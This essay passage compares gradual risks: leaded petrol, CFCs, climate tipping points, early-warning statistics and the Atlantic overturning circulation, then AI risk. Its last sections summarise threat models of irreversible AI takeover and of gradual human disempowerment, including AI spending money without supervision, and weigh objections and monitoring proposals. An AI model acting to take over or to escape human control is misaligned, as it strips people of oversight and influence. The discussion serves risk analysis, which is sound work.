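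## Are gradual risks easier to manage?

A gradual risk leaves more time to act, but people can use that time only if they notice the harm, trace it to a cause and have the power to stop it. Incident reporting can miss gradual harm because there may be no distinct incident to report. Leaded petrol harmed children in nearly every country for decades, and hardly any of that harm came as an event that someone could have investigated.

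### Ninety-eight years of leaded petrol

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that adding a little tetraethyl lead to gasoline stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel in the cylinder ignites at the wrong moment. A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, began selling leaded gasoline in February 1923. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in July 2021.

An early accident gave people a chance to stop using the additive much sooner. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made it. The makers suspended sales the next spring, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to study the problem. In about seven months, the committee examined 252 men in Ohio, many of them drivers or garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use might cause slower and less obvious disease,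 and it asked for the research to continue. Manufacturers resumed sales after making their factories safer, which addressed the poisoning that had killed workers within days but not the kind that took years.

In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with a lot of lead in their baby teeth scored, on average, about four points lower on IQ tests than children with little. No parent could notice this slow harm in a single child, because healthy children's scores vary far more than that. But if a country's average falls from 100 to 96 and the spread stays the same, the share of children scoring below 70 rises from about 2.3% to 4.2%.

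It was hard to trace the harm to lead because everyone had been exposed. For about forty years the leading expert on lead was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the lead and car industries. He found lead in everyone he tested, even in remote Mexican villages, and concluded that it was natural, but the people he used for comparison were contaminated too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had struggled to keep stray lead out of his measurements of the Earth's age, estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount.

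In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of a fault that no laboratory test could have revealed. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population, and people discovered the fault in more or less that way. He adds that deaths attract attention, but people may not notice something that makes them slightly less intelligent or more aggressive.

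The companies that profited from leaded petrol also resisted efforts to limit it. General Motors' engineers knew that alcohol prevented knocking too, but the company couldn't patent it. Ethyl Corporation, the main American maker of the lead additive, sued over the first national limits on lead in petrol and lost in 1976. In 2010 another maker, Innospec, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales.

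Health was only part of the reason the United States began to remove lead from gasoline. Lead also ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers started fitting in 1975. Blood surveys showed that average lead levels fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, so officials had clear evidence within four years that removing lead from gasoline reduced exposure. The damage to children already exposed was largely permanent, but each country that removed the lead protected the children born afterwards.

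### How the ozone layer got a treaty

Thomas Midgley, who had led the work on leaded petrol, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. CFCs went on sale around 1930. They don't burn and are barely toxic, so they seemed much safer than the gases they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

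British scientists had been measuring ozone above Halley, their base in Antarctica, since the 1950s. In May 1985 they reported that October ozone levels there had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, and then tightened it until it ended nearly all CFC production.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 1923 | About 1930 |
| First serious warning of harm to the public | 1925 | 1974 |
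| Measurement that made the harm hard to dismiss | 1979 | 1985 |
| Worldwide end, apart from small or illegal uses | 2021 | 2010 |
| Years from that measurement to the end | 42 | 25 |

The two histories are fairly similar in length, at 98 and 80 years from the first sale. CFCs were in use for more than forty years before anyone suspected they were harmful. The histories differ more in what happened after the warning.

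The Halley record began before most of the damage, so scientists had the baseline that Kehoe lacked. CFCs have no significant natural source, which left little doubt about where they came from. A few large firms made most of them and fought restrictions for about a decade. But these firms could also make the replacements, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest, came out in favour of international limits. Governments had a reason to act together, because one country's CFCs thin the ozone over every other country. Lead from petrol mostly harms people near the road, so each country decided separately whether to restrict it.

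People were also lucky that industry used chlorine compounds. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have used bromine compounds instead, and bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. He thought this would have caused a catastrophic loss of ozone everywhere by the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it. The Halley instrument would have recorded the loss, but governments would have had much less time to respond.

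### Why climate change is only partly gradual

The ozone layer is healing slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Scientists expect it to recover over Antarctica only around 2066. Carbon dioxide lasts much longer. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, and some of it will stay in the air for thousands of years. Warming depends mainly on the total emitted so far, at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, so each year at the present rate adds about

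0.45°C × 40/1,000 = 0.018°C,

or 0.18°C per decade. If everyone halved their emissions tomorrow, the world would keep warming at about half that rate. If they stopped emitting altogether, the temperature would roughly level off, but it would not fall back for centuries. A lower speed limit, by contrast, can reduce deaths in the same year.

Waiting for more evidence therefore adds to the warming. If emissions fall steadily to zero over the next thirty years, they will add 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and about 0.27°C of warming. If governments first study the question for ten years while emissions continue at the present rate, the total rises to a trillion tonnes and 0.45°C. They could remove some of the carbon dioxide later, but nobody has done so cheaply on anything like this scale.

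Parts of the climate system may also pass thresholds. As the surface of the Greenland ice sheet melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster, so beyond some point it could keep shrinking even if warming stopped. Estimates of that threshold range from about 0.8 to 3°C of warming, and the world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C. The ice would take a thousand years or more to disappear, but the risk is still sudden if the ice sheet passes its threshold before governments can stop the warming.

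### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Researchers hope to detect some thresholds in advance by measuring how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. A ball pushed up the side of a steep bowl rolls quickly back to the bottom. If the bowl gradually flattens, the same push sends the ball further and it takes longer to return. Many systems also recover more slowly as they approach a threshold, which scientists call *critical slowing down*.

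Suppose that *t* years after a disturbance, a fraction e^(−λ*t*) of it remains, where λ is the recovery rate. Random shocks, such as unusual weather, keep disturbing the system. Each shock's contribution to the variance fades as e^(−2λ*t*), and adding up the contributions of all past shocks gives

variance ∝ 1/(2λ).

The correlation between one year and the next is

e^(−λ).

If λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. A disturbance that used to halve in about eight months now takes about seven years to do so. A rise in both measures is therefore some evidence that the system is losing stability, even if its average hasn't changed.

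Slow recovery also makes the warning signs harder to measure, because each year's measurement resembles the last and adds little information. For estimating the variance, twenty yearly measurements give about as much information as 15 independent ones when the correlation between consecutive years is 0.37, but only about as much as two when it is 0.90.

Some shifts give no such warning. A large enough shock can tip a system that hasn't become any less stable. A system can also tip because conditions change too fast for it to follow, even if the same change would be harmless if it happened slowly. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) tested the standard indicators on a simple Atlantic model of this kind and found that they often signalled imminent tipping in runs that stayed stable.

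False alarms are a serious problem even in favourable cases. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found in a simulation that indicators set to catch 90% of approaching transitions also raised an alarm in about half the stable cases. If 10 systems out of 100 were approaching a transition, the indicators would catch nine and raise about 45 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

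Studies of past collapses can make the method look better than it is. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that if researchers select systems because they collapsed, some will have collapsed by chance, and the data from before a chance collapse can contain the same rising pattern. In a test on beehives, slower temperature recovery gave no usable warning that a colony would collapse, according to *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026).

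### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, carries warm water north and returns cold water south. It keeps Europe warm and affects rainfall around the world, as Keating explains in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?* The water cools as it flows north, and it sinks because it is cold and salty. Warming and fresh water from rain and melting ice make it lighter, so less of it sinks. The weaker circulation then brings less salt north, which can weaken it further.

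The RAPID array, a line of instruments across the Atlantic at 26°N, has measured the flow of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) since 2004. *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* (Rahmstorf and Caesar, 2026) calculates a decline of 0.95 sverdrups per decade from an average of about 17 (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres per second). Chance alone would produce a trend at least that large about one time in six. The National Oceanography Centre's *Latest RAPID data charts the weakening trend in the AMOC* (2025) gives a similar decline and says scientists need measurements until at least 2034 to tell whether it is natural. The Centre's *Latest AMOC data continues to show a weakening trend* (2026) adds another year of data, which still shows weakening.

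Rahmstorf and Caesar argue that the other evidence makes a real slowdown likely. The deep flow along the western side of the ocean has weakened by about 2.6 sverdrups per decade. This trend is much clearer, though the deep flow is only part of the circulation. They also compile eleven records, including indirect ones based on temperature and salt. All eleven decline over their full length, and six of the declines are statistically significant. That agreement is impressive, but the records are not all independent, because some rely on overlapping ocean measurements and several use models to estimate the flow's strength from those measurements.

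*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used rising variance and correlation in sea temperatures to estimate that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a range from 2025 to 2095. Lohmann doubts that such dates are reliable. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) models an ocean where water sinks in two regions that can shut down separately. The warning signals depend heavily on what scientists measure, and they may not distinguish a partial collapse from a full one. Lohmann also notes that in some models the circulation collapses with no warning in the strength of the flow.

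Another difficulty is the time needed to collect the evidence. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found that the signals in one climate model gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The RAPID array has monitored the real circulation for 22 years. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the statistical signals changed with the period they analysed, and proposed instead measuring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. By their measure, the real circulation is heading towards a threshold.

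Climate model results are more reassuring. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 models under extreme warming or large additions of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. A weakened circulation could still do great harm, and some researchers would call a large enough weakening a collapse.

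The models may also be too stable. Boers (2026), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, looked for slower recovery in North Atlantic sea temperatures in 27 models' simulations of the past. None showed it, although the observed temperatures do. He thinks this difference could mean the real circulation is losing stability in a way the models don't reproduce. Changes in how people measured sea temperature since the nineteenth century may instead have distorted the observed signal.

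*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 meeting of 61 experts. They broadly agreed that warming will weaken the circulation and that early-warning statistics are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. They disagreed about whether the circulation has already weakened and whether it could pass a tipping point under realistic emissions.

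Less warming lowers the risk wherever the threshold is, so governments can justify cutting emissions without a reliable warning of collapse. They would need such a warning if they planned to delay deep cuts until collapse was close, but those cuts take decades and would probably come too late.

### AI risks that accumulate

Most of the dispute about AI described so far concerns a takeover that people could not reverse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this a *decisive* risk and contrasts it with an *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

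Her example is set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices are full of security holes. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people no longer know which reports to believe, and governments too busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without these earlier problems might have survived the same attack.

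One objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That makes a global crisis more plausible, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. Humanity recovered from Covid-19, and connections also let countries send each other help. Her scenario gives more reason to think that separate harms can make one another worse than to think that they would cause permanent collapse.

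Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, somewhat like the control of nuclear weapons, to guard against decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she wants many regulators to watch their own sectors and share what they find, because harms that look tolerable separately may be dangerous together.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a slower danger that requires neither a collapse nor an AI plotting against people. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Another, less obvious reason, the paper argues, is that these systems can't run without human work. A company has to pay workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. A government needs taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

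If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. People could lose influence this way without anyone intending it. Citizens could still vote, but a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens' consent. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to teach, police and run the country, and AI might remove that dependence too.

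Fixing one system can also weaken another. If people lose their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the government for money while the government depended less on them. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay rich but lose control, while in the worse version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities.

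The milder version would be particularly hard to notice because growth and incomes could look excellent throughout. In a passage that Wentworth quotes, Christiano similarly expected that there might never be a moment when most people agreed things had gone wrong.

### Would people have time to stop it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and changes in public opinion. He argues that people usually resist when they lose jobs, money or rights, and that a process lasting decades would give them many chances to do so. People also decide whether to adopt a technology, and they act on what they expect it to do. Jedlička doesn't conclude that the outcome would be safe, because fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious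 upheaval before the AI arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may also lose the ability to resist. Strikes work because employers need workers, and AI could reduce that need. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and persuasion, as tobacco companies did. A government with automated police may have less to fear from protests.

Gradual risks can become harder to manage if unsolved problems reduce a society's ability to fix new ones. Suppose 11 serious problems arise each year and a society can fix ten. If its capacity stays at ten, the backlog after 25 years is 25 problems. Now suppose that for every ten unsolved problems, it can fix one fewer a year. The backlog grows to 16 after ten years, 57 after twenty and 98 after 25, when the society can fix almost nothing. After five years, cutting the number of new problems by 15% would stop the backlog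 from growing. After twenty, the cut would have to be about 61%.

But if every ten unsolved problems frighten people into fixing one more each year, the backlog levels off at ten. Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about which of these effects would be stronger. Past cases show both effects. The ozone hole led governments to act, while profits from leaded petrol paid for research that helped delay action. AI could differ from both cases if it replaces most human work, but until then people still have votes and bargaining power, and a strong reason to use them early.

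To manage a gradual loss of influence to AI, people would need to know how much they are losing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. These measurements would still be useful, especially if governments start collecting them while people still run most things, because later there may be no baseline to compare them with.

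### Feedback that comes in time

Gradual risks are easier to manage when people can see the harm, trace it and reverse it before too much becomes permanent. Speed is a poor guide to whether they can. A car crash takes a second, but investigators can learn from it within weeks. Leaded petrol did its damage slowly, and most governments took more than fifty years to begin removing it. Classifying risks by whether people get feedback in time to act on it is more useful than classifying them by speed.

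People may not know in advance whether a gradual risk will be easy to manage, but they can sometimes make it easier. They can start measuring before they suspect harm, keep an unexposed group for comparison, and avoid depending on anything they may need to stop using. Scientists at Halley, in Antarctica, had measured ozone for about twenty years before they had anything alarming to report.
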